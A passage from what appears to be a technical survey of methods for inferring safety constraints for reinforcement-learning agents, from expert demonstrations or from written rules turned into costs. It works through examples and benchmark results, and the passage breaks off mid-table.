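The blog post *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* applies the method to a miniature robot car in a model town. The car received a reward for speed and had to learn from demonstrations to stay in the right-hand lane. The expert was a program with access to the exact coordinates of the car and the road. After 4 million training steps, the car drove well and, on the larger of two loops, spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as a car trained only for speed. Two other cars, one trained with a hand-designed reward and one with a reward learned entirely from demonstrations, stayed in the lane more but hardly moved. The trained policy also managed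 to drive a real car for a few laps. None of the alternatives was a constrained method with a multiplier, so the experiment supports learning the constraint from demonstrations but does not test whether the multiplier is needed.

The main objection to learning a penalty instead of a ban is that the penalty may fail when the rewards change. In their survey, Liu and colleagues give an example with two paths, worth 10 and 9, where the expert always takes the second. A learner can explain this with a ban on the first path or with a small penalty, such as 1.5, which lowers that path's value to 8.5. Both explanations lead to the same behaviour in the original environment. If the second path's reward then drops to 8, a learner with the ban still takes it, but a learner with the penalty switches to the forbidden path.

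Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that folding the constraint into the reward simplifies the problem, but the resulting policy may not stay safe in a new environment.

The penalty method failed the transfer tests of 2021, which seems to support this objection, but it failed by making agents too cautious, whereas the example with two paths predicts violations. A developer could multiply the learned penalty by a large number before using it elsewhere to make it act more like a ban, but this would also multiply any small penalties that the network had wrongly assigned to safe behaviour. For a single task in a fixed environment, the simpler method looks better. If the constraint has to work for other tasks or robots, the developer still has to find the right scale for the penalty, and Liu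 and colleagues point out that this amounts to solving the constrained problem.

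## Constraints learned from safe demonstrations alone

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually identifies what experts avoided by letting a learner act in a simulator and comparing its behaviour with theirs. But a power company may have years of records of safe operation and no simulator it trusts. Those records contain only allowed behaviour, so they don't show how much further the operators could safely have gone.

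### Two rules that fit the same trips

The courier's ten trips around the park fit a rule that bans only the park. They fit almost as well with a rule that bans both the park and the industrial estate, because the route through the estate pays so badly that the courier would probably avoid it anyway.

Suppose the next delivery is on the far side of the estate, and walking through it gives a reward of −3 while going around it gives −8. A learner with the first rule walks through, while a learner with the second goes around. If the estate is off limits, the first learner violates the constraint. If it isn't, the second gives up 5 units of reward unnecessarily.

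A constraint is identifiable from a set of demonstrations if every cost function that explains them permits the same policies. These cost functions can differ in scale, since doubling both the costs and the budget doesn't change which policies are permitted. The courier's constraint is not identifiable from these trips, because some cost functions that explain them permit different policies.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which the costs and budgets are known and the learner infers the reward. The delivery robot shows why this is difficult. Its two routes have rewards of 10 and 6 and costs of 40 and 10, and its budget of 25 makes it take each route half the time. Adding a tenth of each route's cost to its reward gives 14 and 7. This change adds at most 2.5 to the expected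 reward of any policy within the budget, and the half-and-half policy gets the full 2.5, so it is still the best. An observer therefore can't tell whether the robot has the original rewards or ones that include a small bonus for danger.

If a new route opens with a reward of 11 and no cost, a robot with the original rewards always takes it, whereas a robot with rewards of 14 and 7 takes the fast route 62.5% of the time and uses its whole budget. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics and constraints only if the demonstrations determine it up to a constant. They too object to incorporating a constraint into the reward, even though the combined reward can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly in their setting.

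Their theorems concern rewards, so they don't apply directly to learned costs, but demonstrations of one task still leave several explanations open. Choosing among these explanations requires something beyond the demonstrations, such as an assumption about the form of the cost or how good the experts are, or a written rule that a language model turns into costs.

### The convex hull of safe behaviour

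One solution is to permit only behaviour that is safe under every explanation of the demonstrations. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this with Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Unlike most methods for inferring constraints, CoCoRL doesn't need to know the experts' rewards, so it can use recordings of drivers who had different destinations and preferences but followed the same rules.

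It assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the kerb:

c(s, a) = φ · f(s, a)

Here f(s, a) is the list of features and φ the list of unknown weights. Let F(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The expected total cost is then J_c(π) = φ · F(π). Suppose there are k safe policies π_1 to π_k, and a new policy has feature totals that are a weighted average of theirs:

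F(π) = w_1 F(π_1) + … + w_k F(π_k)

where the weights w_i are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. Multiplying both sides by φ gives

J_c(π) = w_1 J_c(π_1) + … + w_k J_c(π_k) ≤ d

because an average of numbers that are all at most d is itself at most d. The argument never uses the values of φ or d, so the learner needs neither. It also works for any number of constraints at once.

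Suppose the delivery robot's cost depends on two features. Each step in the corridor where people walk costs 1, and each step on wet floor costs 2. The budget is 25. The learner is given the features and three safe demonstrations, but not the costs or the budget.

| Behaviour | Corridor steps | Wet-floor steps | True cost | In the convex hull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration A | 20 | 0 | 20 | yes |
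| Demonstration B | 0 | 10 | 20 | yes |
| Demonstration C, waiting at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| New route 1 | 12 | 2 | 16 | yes |
| New route 2 | 24 | 0 | 24 | no |
| New route 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 | no |

New route 1 is a mix of 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, so the robot may take it even though nobody has demonstrated it. The robot rejects route 3, which is unsafe, and also route 2, which is safe. But the demonstrations would look the same if the budget were 20, which would make route 2 unsafe. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, some rewards and costs would make all the demonstrations optimal and the policy unsafe. Without further assumptions, no method can permit more than CoCoRL and still guarantee safety.

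This caution can exclude a route that seems safer than those CoCoRL allows. Without demonstration C, the hull shrinks to the line between A and B, which does not include route 1. The nearest mixture with 12 corridor steps has 4 steps on wet floor, while route 1 has only 2. CoCoRL still excludes route 1 because it does not assume that lower feature values are safer. For some features, such as distance from people, lower values are more dangerous.

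More demonstrations enlarge the hull. If the rewards are also weighted sums of the features, the best policy for any task is at a corner of the true safe set, so the learner needs one demonstration at each relevant corner. Lindner and colleagues show that the lost reward eventually reaches zero if the demonstrations are optimal and their tasks come from the same distribution as the new ones. With ten corners, their bound requires about 1,060 demonstrations to bring the probability of losing any reward below 5%, and the number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features.

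A demonstration here means a whole policy rather than a single run, because an unsafe policy can still produce a safe run. For example, a driver may speed through a junction and happen to meet nobody. The learner has to estimate each policy's feature totals from several runs, and halving the permitted error takes four times as many runs.

### Grid worlds and a road junction

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells. CoCoRL always found safe policies, and their reward approached the highest that a safe policy could earn as the number of demonstrations grew. Three methods that learned a penalty by inverse reinforcement learning all produced unsafe policies, although one of them was given the true rewards. Replaying the best demonstrated policy worked exactly as well as CoCoRL until the dynamics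 changed, when it became unsafe. CoCoRL stayed safe because the argument for its safety depends on the feature totals and not on how the agent produces them.

In a driving simulator, a car approached a four-way junction. The demonstrations came from policies optimised for different rewards under the same constraints. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high rewards without breaking the constraints. It also did so when the demonstrations contained only left and right turns and the new task was to drive straight on, and when it learned the constraints among defensive drivers and was then tested among aggressive ones. Crashes also lowered the reward, and the penalty methods mostly avoided them, but these methods violated speed limits and safe distances when keeping to them conflicted with the reward.

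When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, so the car stood still before the junction and received no reward. The results also depended heavily on the features, which included indicators for crashing and leaving the road. The safety guarantee doesn't cover hazards missing from the features, such as wet floors if the developer forgot to include them.

### Several tasks with known rewards

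*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) also learns one constraint from several tasks, but assumes that the reward of each task is known. Its example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. Training alternates between policy and constraint as in the single-task methods, but each task has its own policy and all tasks share one constraint. Each constraint update picks, from a given family, the constraint that assigns the learned policies the most cost relative to the experts.

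Learning constraints from safe demonstrations of a single task tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, especially if the learner acts partly at random and so visits every state. Demonstrations of a second task can correct this. For example, if a robot opens the cupboard only when washing up, demonstrations of washing up show that opening it is allowed.

The method has to keep a separate Lagrange multiplier for each task. Suppose the delivery robot has a second job, for which the fast route earns 12 instead of 10, and the budget still limits it to taking the fast route half the time. For the two routes to be equally good after the penalty, the penalty must be 4 higher on the fast route for the first job and 6 higher for the second, so no single penalty explains both. Costs of 40 for the fast route and 10 for the slow one explain both jobs, with multipliers of 4/30 for the first and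 6/30 for the second. Lindner and colleagues prove that a shared penalty may not exist even when the rewards are known. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth's argument for dropping the multiplier therefore doesn't extend to several tasks.

Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the true constraint exactly, apart from its scale. In the example with two features, the boundary is a straight line, so two experts who use their whole budget can determine it. For instance, one could take 25 corridor steps and the other 5 corridor steps and 10 wet-floor steps. In general, the condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 400 for a ten-by-ten grid with four moves. The constraint must also keep each expert from earning more reward, and no expert policy may be a mixture of the others.

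They conclude that exact recovery is the wrong goal for realistic problems and prove a weaker result for a single task: the learned constraint leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert, and its true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. In simulated control tasks, they recovered some true constraints when the constraint family was simple, and matched the experts' safety and reward with neural networks.

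They object that CoCoRL only replays expert behaviour and so may do very badly on a new task. They are right if the features record visits to each state-action pair, because the hull then contains only mixtures of the demonstrations. The objection is too strong when there are a few well-chosen features, as with the car that learned to drive straight on from demonstrations of turns. Which method is better depends on what is known. CoCoRL needs good features but can work without rewards, while Kim and colleagues' method needs the rewards and a family of constraints that contains the true one.

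### What an expert at the boundary reveals

Control engineers instead use the fact that good experts often go right up to the limit. Suppose a robot's reward at position x is −(x − 10)², which is highest at x = 10, but an expert always stops at 6. The reward is still rising at 6, with a slope of 2 × (10 − 6) = 8, so an optimal expert would stop there only if a constraint prevented it from going further. A boundary must therefore pass through 6.

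The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this idea for whole trajectories. An optimal trajectory obeys the constraint at every step. Each step has a nonnegative multiplier that measures how strongly the constraint limits the reward, and the multiplier is zero wherever the trajectory is away from the constraint boundary. Once the dynamics are taken into account, the gradient of the reward equals the gradient of the constraint times the multiplier. In the example, the constraint x ≤ 6 has a multiplier of 8. Inverse optimal control with constraints works backwards, searching for a constraint under which the demonstrations satisfy these conditions.

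*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) infers constraints for systems whose next state is a known linear function of the current state and action. If the constraint boundary is flat and the steps at which the expert touched it are known, a few such points determine it exactly, just as two points determine a line. Usually those steps are unknown, and the algorithm then adds one constraint at a time, alternately adjusting its position and the multipliers to reduce the violation of the KKT conditions.

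This requires very little data because each contact with the boundary is informative. But it infers a constraint wherever the expert holds back, so if a cautious expert stops at 5 when the limit is 6, the inferred boundary is at 5.

### Imagined trajectories that pay too well

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, extend the approach to robots with unknown dynamics and constraints of unknown shape. Their method is called Counterfactual KKT, or CF-KKT. It needs a known reward and safe expert trajectories, and works in four steps:

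1. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, using only the experts' recorded steps.
2. The program takes a stretch of 24 expert steps, changes the actions at random in 64 different ways, and uses the network to imagine where each version would lead.
3. It adds up the reward of each imagined trajectory and an estimate of what the robot could still earn afterwards. It keeps the trajectories that beat the expert's own actions, which it also runs through the network so that both sides share some of the same errors.
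4. A second network learns the constraint. Training raises its output on the imagined trajectories that paid better, and makes the experts' steps satisfy a simplified version of the KKT conditions.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* had already used computed unsafe trajectories as evidence in 2018, but its method relied on known dynamics. A proof by contradiction justifies treating higher-reward trajectories as forbidden. Suppose an optimal expert earns a reward of 100 from some point onwards, while an alternative would earn 30 over the next 24 steps and end in a state from which the best permitted continuation earns 75. If all 24 steps were permitted, the expert could have earned 105 and would not be optimal. So at least one of those steps must break the constraint.

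The main comparison is with ICSDICE, a 2024 method that also learns from recorded data without further exploration. ICSDICE needs a second set of recordings from worse policies, some of which break the constraint. It uses these to construct behaviour that earns more reward than the experts, then uses that behaviour to locate the unsafe regions. In the robot experiments, both methods had 50,000 expert steps, and ICSDICE had another 200,000 steps from the second set.

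In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned forbidden area with the true one by dividing their overlap by their combined area. This ratio averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. A planner spent 4% to 9% of its steps in forbidden areas when it used the maps learned by CF-KKT, and 14% to 21% when it used those learned by ICSDICE.

The next table gives the average number of violations per 1,000-step episode for five simulated walking robots, over ten training runs. The last two columns give the share of the lower-quality recordings that the true constraint and CF-KKT's learned constraint allow.

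| Robot and forbidden behaviour | ICSDICE violations | CF-KKT violations | Truly allowed | Allowed by CF-KKT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, moving too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, turning its joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, bending its foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, going too far back | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker, moving too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

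CF-KKT had fewer violations on all five tasks. It earned more reward on the second and third tasks but less on the other three. It was also stricter than the true constraint on every task, so part of the improvement may come from general strictness. On the second and third tasks, it ranked a safe state as safer than an unsafe one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

CF-KKT learned the constraint from the experts, but Zhang and colleagues then trained each policy on both sets of recordings, not only the safe one, after removing the steps that violated the learned constraint. A developer with only safe demonstrations would have less data to train on.

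Removing parts of the method shows that the network learns which direction is more dangerous from the imagined trajectories and where the danger starts from the experts' behaviour. With only the imagined trajectories, the network was best at ranking states by safety, but it rejected every recorded step, and the robots hardly moved or earned very little reward. With only the KKT conditions, the network was too permissive on four of the five tasks.

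### How good must the expert and the model be?

The proof requires a perfectly optimal expert, exact dynamics and an exact estimate of future reward. A suboptimal expert makes the constraint too strict. If a careful expert earns a reward of 90 where the rules allow 100, a permitted alternative that earns 95 counts as forbidden. With inaccurate dynamics, the network may overestimate the reward of a permitted trajectory, and the program then marks that trajectory as forbidden. The network may also underestimate the reward of a forbidden trajectory, and the program then discards useful evidence.

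Zhang and colleagues did not vary the quality of the experts, but one of their experiments hints at its effect. They gave the program a single expert trajectory and told it that the constraint was a limit on how far back a robot may go, so it only had to find the number. The true limit was −3, and the program found −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for Ant. The Ant estimate forbids almost a third of the permitted space behind the origin. They link this larger error to the Ant demonstrations, which fitted the optimality conditions less well. The error is in the direction one would expect if the expert stopped short of the limit. ICSDICE did worse on both, finding −1.23 for HalfCheetah and −3.99 for Ant, and its Ant estimate would permit violations of the true limit.

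The evidence on the dynamics is more reassuring. Zhang and colleagues checked the selected trajectories against the true constraint and found that between 92% and 100% of them, depending on the task, contained at least one forbidden state. This is surprising because the network had seen only expert actions and had to predict 24 steps ahead, and the imagined actions were often far from the experts'. The random changes were so large that, starting from a neutral action, about 62% of the values would end up at the motors' limits.

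The check applied the true constraint to the states the network predicted, not to the states a real robot would have reached. That is a fair test for these tasks, because whether a state is forbidden doesn't depend on how the robot got there. It wouldn't be enough for a constraint on actions and their consequences. On the task with a joint-speed limit, violent random actions also broke the limit at the first step of every selected trajectory, which provides plenty of clearly unsafe examples but few near the boundary.

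Knowing the true reward also matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a learned estimate, violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 for HalfCheetah and from 15.3 to 89.4 for the Ant with limited joint speeds. Training the estimate to match the slopes of the true reward reduced violations to 51.1 and 67.0, but this requires knowing those slopes, which is almost as much as knowing the reward itself.

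### Pessimistic values in place of a cost

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns without trying to recover a constraint. Q-learning estimates the total reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given state, called the Q-value. SafeQIL is a form of Q-learning that changes what the Q-value measures.

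A classifier estimates the probability p that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The agent's reward for a step is then roughly

p · r + (1 − p) · log p

In a familiar state, p is close to 1 and the agent gets the ordinary reward. If the reward is 1 and p is 0.5, it gets 0.15, and if p is 0.1, it gets −1.97. Unfamiliar states carry a penalty, but an action that leads back to familiar ones can still have a good value. SafeQIL also lowers the value of an unfamiliar state when it exceeds that of the most similar demonstrated step. If a shortcut is valued at 50 and the most similar demonstrated step at 20, SafeQIL lowers the shortcut's value, so the agent has much less reason to take it.

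The agent still learns by trial and error, so SafeQIL doesn't avoid violations during training. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with 40 demonstrations by a person at a keyboard who never incurred a cost. The table compares SafeQIL with VICRL, the earlier method that learns a distribution over constraints, and with an agent trained only for reward. Each entry gives reward / cost, averaged over three training runs.

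| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Reward only | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point Goal | 5.27 / 34.22 | 21.87 / 62.97 | 27.47 / 49.15 | 11.39 / 0 |
| Point Circle | 27.06 / 29.28 | 26.29 / 5.49 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 24.28 / 0 |
| Car Button | −3.81 / 70.11 | −14.12 / 34.65 | 19.49 / 299.27 | 14.11 / 0 |
| Car Push | −0.62 / 57.20 | −9.05 / 55.80 | 1.50 / 245.36 | 7.46 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced cost by 30% to 93% compared with training for reward alone. VICRL, which infers constraints, had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL is consistently safer than such methods. SafeQIL earned more reward than VICRL on those three tasks. Both methods had negative rewards on the two car tasks, so neither learned to do them. The human demonstrator earned more reward at a lower cost than SafeQIL on every task except Point Circle,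 where SafeQIL earned slightly more reward.

The penalty for unfamiliar states seems to account for most of the reduction in cost, since removing it on Point Goal raised the cost to 44.99. Removing the cap on values lowered the average cost to 29.02, but the results varied much more between runs.

SafeQIL's values combine safety with the reward of one task, so the method yields no separate cost function to reuse on another task. It also treats anything unfamiliar as unsafe, so its success depends heavily on how much the demonstrations cover. Nearly all the methods generally got worse when Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations from 40 to as many as 320, although more demonstrations should improve coverage. They suspect that the person's driving style changed over several days of recording, so that similar states came with conflicting actions. A change of style would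 help CoCoRL, because any new safe policy can only enlarge the hull.

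## Costs read from written rules

Watching a courier avoid a park on ten trips doesn't reveal whether the industrial estate is also off limits, but the courier's employer could settle that in one sentence. Many of the safety rules people follow are already written down in highway codes, workplace manuals and notices on doors. The difficulty is turning a written rule into a cost for each state and action.

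### HazardWorld

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces HazardWorld, a benchmark for this problem. In its simpler version, an agent walks around a 13-by-13 grid, seeing only the 7-by-7 area around it, and collects a ball, a box and a key for 1, 2 and 3 points. Some cells contain lava, water or grass. Each episode has one rule in ordinary English. Budgetary rules limit how often the agent may step on something, and relational rules set a minimum distance from it. Sequential rules depend on earlier events, for example "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass". A second version uses a Safety Gym robot that must avoid objects such as vases and pillars.

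Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the rules. Each worker saw a picture of the environment and a specification, such as lava as the dangerous block and 5 as the limit, and had to explain the situation to a friend. A student then removed entries like "good" and "asdf". The benchmark has 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for the robot, and cost about $1,500 to build.

Every sentence began as a formal specification, so each has a correct cost function to test against. Most real rules have no such specification. Yang and colleagues give the example of telling a cleaning robot not to get too close to the TV. Someone would still have to decide what distance counts as too close.

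Even an exact rule can change meaning when it becomes a CMDP constraint. One worker wrote that the agent's special shoes survive lava up to five times. The CMDP limits only the average number of lava steps to five per episode, so a policy that takes ten in half of its episodes and none in the rest meets the limit, although it ruins the shoes half the time. Yang and colleagues leave stricter constraints to later work.

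### What the interpreter learned from

Their agent consists of two neural networks. The first, the constraint interpreter, takes the rule and the current view and produces a mask with a 1 for each visible cell that contains the forbidden thing and a 0 for the others. It also estimates how many visits the rule allows. For sequential rules it keeps a memory, so the water cells can change from 0 to 1 once the agent has walked on grass. The second network chooses the actions, using the mask, the estimated limit and a running count of visits beyond it. Masks can be added together, so the agent can follow several rules at once after training on one at a time.

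The interpreter trains first, on trajectories from a random policy. The program uses the true cost specification to compute the correct mask for each view and the correct limit for each sentence, and the interpreter learns to reproduce both. These labels are more detailed than a cost value, since they include a correct answer for each of 49 cells. The policy then trains on the interpreter's costs. Lou and colleagues write that this method did not require a ground-truth cost, and Wang and colleagues write that the interpreter learns without explicit supervision, but both descriptions fit only the policy's training. Yang and colleagues suggest training the interpreter without such labels in future.

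The interpreter is useful because it works for more than one rule and task. In the main test, the key was worth −3 points instead of 3, the rules had new wording, and the agent had to learn the new task without any penalties from the true cost. Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward of existing approaches and up to 1.8 times fewer violations. One of those approaches used the same constrained algorithm but fed the sentence and the view into a single network. However, the new sentences described the same set of constraints as the training sentences, so the test did not cover new kinds of danger.

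### Matching a rule to a description

Lou and colleagues avoid writing a cost function for each rule by using language models that already know what words mean. Their method computes the cost in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 condenses the rule. If a user writes "My boots melt on anything hot and I can't afford another pair", the result might be "avoid lava".
2. A smaller language model, the encoder, turns the condensed rule into a list of numbers, the vector h_c.
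3. A program describes the agent's situation in words, such as "the agent is on lava", and the encoder turns this description into a second vector, h_o.
4. The cost ĉ is 1 if the similarity of the two vectors exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(h_c, h_o) = h_c · h_o / (|h_c| |h_o|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity threshold was 0.4 on the HazardWorld grid and 0.55 for a Safety-Gymnasium robot. PPO-Lagrangian then uses the predicted costs in place of true ones.

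The encoder first needs extra training, because general-purpose vectors don't separate the rules well enough. Lou and colleagues trained it on pairs of condensed rules, with a target similarity of 1 if both rules forbade the same thing and 0 otherwise. Ten rounds of 128 pairs raised recall, the share of true violations the model flags, from 86.6% to 98.0%. Precision, the share of flags that are true violations, rose from 87.4% to 89.8%.

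In a sample with 1,000 true violations, these rates would give the following counts:

| | Violations found | Violations missed | False alarms | Total predicted cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before extra training | 866 | 134 | 125 | 991 |
| After extra training | 980 | 20 | 111 | 1,091 |

The total was more accurate before the extra training, but only because the errors cancelled out. A policy could learn to exploit the 134 missed violations, and the total would then be wrong. The trained encoder overestimates the total by 9%. If this error were spread evenly, it would effectively lower the two-route delivery robot's budget from 25 to 22.9, and the robot would earn 7.72 instead of 8.

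On a layout where a single safe path winds through lava, condensing the rules cut the agent's violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode, at a similar reward. Cost prediction also required an encoder trained on large amounts of text. When Lou and colleagues replaced it with a network that lacked this training, cost prediction failed and policy training collapsed. The same network worked well when the true cost was available and it only had to pass the rule to the policy.

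The main baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, tested on two grid layouts and on robot tasks with 8, 16 and 24 hazards, and CPO, tested only on the robot tasks. Both received the true cost. The policies trained on predicted costs learned to behave safely much as the baselines did, and had fewer violations in some tasks. Lou and colleagues suggest that the predictor flagged some risky but allowed actions, which made the policy more careful. The false alarms in the table fit this explanation. The lower violation counts may therefore come from overestimated costs, and do not show that the predicted costs reflected the rules more accurately than the true costs did.

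Lou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether each description broke the rule. GPT-3.5 led to the lowest reward and the highest cost. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations but still did worse than the vector method. Both models are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest. When training takes millions of steps, using vectors from a small encoder is still likely to take less compute than querying a large model.

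### Where the expert's work goes

Lou and colleagues claim that their method needs no ground-truth cost at any stage of training or evaluation. The policy never receives one, but measuring precision and recall requires the true violations. The description "the agent is on lava" also comes from templates that a programmer wrote and a program fills in from the simulator's data. With one more line of code, that program could return a cost of 1. The encoder's training pairs also require someone to know which rules forbid the same thing, and someone has to choose the threshold.

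The templates can still save work, because a developer writes them once per environment instead of once per rule. Lou and colleagues used 20 rules in each environment, and users could add more in their own words. For a single fixed rule, writing the cost function directly would be easier.

Whoever writes the templates has to know every harmful object in advance, a weakness that Lou and colleagues criticise in cost functions. If no template mentions shed tyres, a rule about debris on the road will never match anything. They point out that an image-captioning model could replace the templates. This would reduce the expert's work, but any object the captions left out would also be missing from the cost.

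Similarity is also a poor test for some rules. "Stay within two steps of the water" and "stay at least two steps from the water" would probably have similar vectors because they share most of their words, but they require opposite behaviour. Other rules depend on what the agent did earlier, and a description of the current moment doesn't include how many steps it has taken on lava or whether it has walked on grass.

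### Rules about a whole run

For a rule such as "do not touch lava after touching grass", either the state must record that the agent has touched grass, or the cost must depend on the whole run so far. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach with the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), and tests it on more than 200 rules about counts, sequences, distances and simple arithmetic. Under one arithmetic rule, the agent starts with 20 health points, loses 3 for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass, regains 1 for each step on water, and must not die.

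The training data comes from a random policy. A script analyses each run and uses templates to write a rule that the run breaks. Each training pair consists of a rule and a run that ends at step T, when it first breaks that rule.

A transformer turns the agent's run up to each step t into a vector H_t, and a language model turns the rule into a vector L. Two losses train both models together. The first compares runs and rules across a batch, making H_T, the vector for the whole run, similar to L if the run broke the rule and dissimilar if it didn't. The image model CLIP learns to match pictures with captions similarly. One run can match several rules. For example, an agent that steps on grass and then on lava breaks both a rule against that sequence and the rule "do not touch lava".

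The second loss compares the steps of a single run and makes H_T more similar to L than any earlier vector is. Suppose the rule is "do not touch lava after touching grass" and the agent steps on floor, lava, grass, floor and lava. Only the fifth step breaks the rule. The second step is also on lava, so the network can separate the two only if H_5 reflects the earlier step on grass.

During policy training, TTCT assigns a cost of 1 for a violation when the similarity passes a threshold. In a test of this detector, recall was 98.2% and the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.887. These figures imply a precision of about 81%, so nearly one in five flagged violations was false.

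### Spreading the cost over earlier steps

A cost that arrives only when the agent breaks the rule gives little guidance about what led to the violation. TTCT therefore also assigns smaller costs to the steps before it. One layer of the network predicts a total Ĉ between 0 and 1 from the rule alone. Another predicts a cost ĉ_t for each step, using the rule and the run so far, with more weight on steps where H_t resembles L. Training reduces the difference between the sum and the predicted total:

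( Σ_{t<T} ĉ_t − Ĉ )²

RLSF copies a segment's label to all of its steps, but that label comes from an evaluator. Here the network predicts both the total and the step costs, and no label determines either. With a total of 0.5 and ten earlier steps, the loss is zero whether each step costs 0.05 or the step on grass costs 0.5 and the others nothing. Any information about which steps are dangerous therefore has to come from the vectors, which the two matching losses have trained, because this loss does not provide it.

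Three examples from Dong and colleagues suggest that the vectors do contain it. Under a rule that allowed eight steps on lava, the cost was almost zero on floor, higher on lava, and highest on the eighth lava step. Under the health-point rule, lava had a higher cost than grass. When the rule forbade grass after lava, even floor steps had small costs, which rose as the agent got closer to grass. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often the costs are sensible.

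### Fewer violations than with the true cost

In the policy experiments, each episode ended as soon as the agent broke its rule, so the average cost is the share of episodes with a violation. The table gives reward / violation rate for the HazardWorld grid and a Safety-Gymnasium robot. FOCOPS is another constrained policy-gradient method. The last column uses only TTCT's violation detector, without costs for earlier steps.

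| Task and algorithm | True cost | Full TTCT | Detector only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 2.71 / 61% | 2.70 / 28% | 2.57 / 56% |
| Grid, PID Lagrangian | 2.00 / 40% | 2.01 / 28% | 2.00 / 52% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 1.53 / 58% | 1.52 / 48% | 0.79 / 43% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.22 / 26% | 0.23 / 19% | −0.62 / 35% |
| Robot, PID Lagrangian | 0.35 / 35% | 0.36 / 11% | −0.08 / 29% |
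| Robot, FOCOPS | −0.63 / 41% | 0.02 / 10% | −0.63 / 23% |

Agents trained with TTCT's predicted costs committed fewer violations than agents trained with the true cost in all six cases, even though TTCT only imitates the function that supplied the true cost. This is mostly because TTCT can assign costs earlier. Suppose an agent breaks a rule by stepping on grass at step 10 and then on lava at step 60. The true cost is 0 for 59 steps and then 1, so the agent needs many episodes to learn that the step on grass mattered. TTCT can assign a cost to that step immediately.

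The comparison is therefore mostly between frequent and rare feedback. With PPO-Lagrangian on the grid, removing the earlier costs raised the violation rate from 28% to 56%, close to the 61% with the true cost. The other results are less clear. The detector alone did worse than the true cost in two of the six cases. With FOCOPS on the robot it did much better, perhaps because of its false alarms.

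An expert could also write a cost with earlier warnings, such as 0.1 for stepping on grass under the rule about grass and lava. Dong and colleagues didn't include such a baseline, so their results don't show that a learned cost is better than a carefully written one. The claim of up to four times fewer violations comes from FOCOPS on the robot, where the agent trained on the true cost had a negative reward and had evidently learned little. On the grid, violations fell by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2.

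Assigning a cost to steps before a violation also penalises permitted behaviour. If the rule allows five steps on lava, the agent is now penalised for those five as well. This didn't noticeably reduce reward in the experiments, but it could where the best permitted route crosses lava once or twice.

As with HazardWorld, the training data depends on formal knowledge of the rules. The script has to detect what happened in each run before it can write a matching rule, and Dong and colleagues wrote a function to check each rule for their comparison with the true cost. But the model can be reused. Without further training, the grid model also worked in a new grid where a wall of lava had a single gap, with a violation rate comparable to that of a policy trained on the true cost. This is a modest form of transfer because the original grid already contained lava.

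### Several agents and the Highway Code

Wang and colleagues extend the vector method to several agents that share a task. Their system, SMALL, condenses the rule and compares it with a description of each agent's situation. It also asks a second language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether the agent is breaking the rule. The cost for agent i is

ĉ_i = v_i · max(0, m_i)

where v_i is the model's answer, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and m_i is a score that rises with the similarity of the rule and the description. The idea is that similarity shows whether a rule is relevant, while the answer shows whether the agent is breaking it. For example, a car in the left lane is relevant to the rule "keep left unless overtaking" but doesn't break it.

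Wang and colleagues tested the system with parts removed on a task where two four-legged robots had to reach targets while avoiding obstacles. The baseline was HAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, which received the rule's vector as an input but no costs.

| Version | Reward | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
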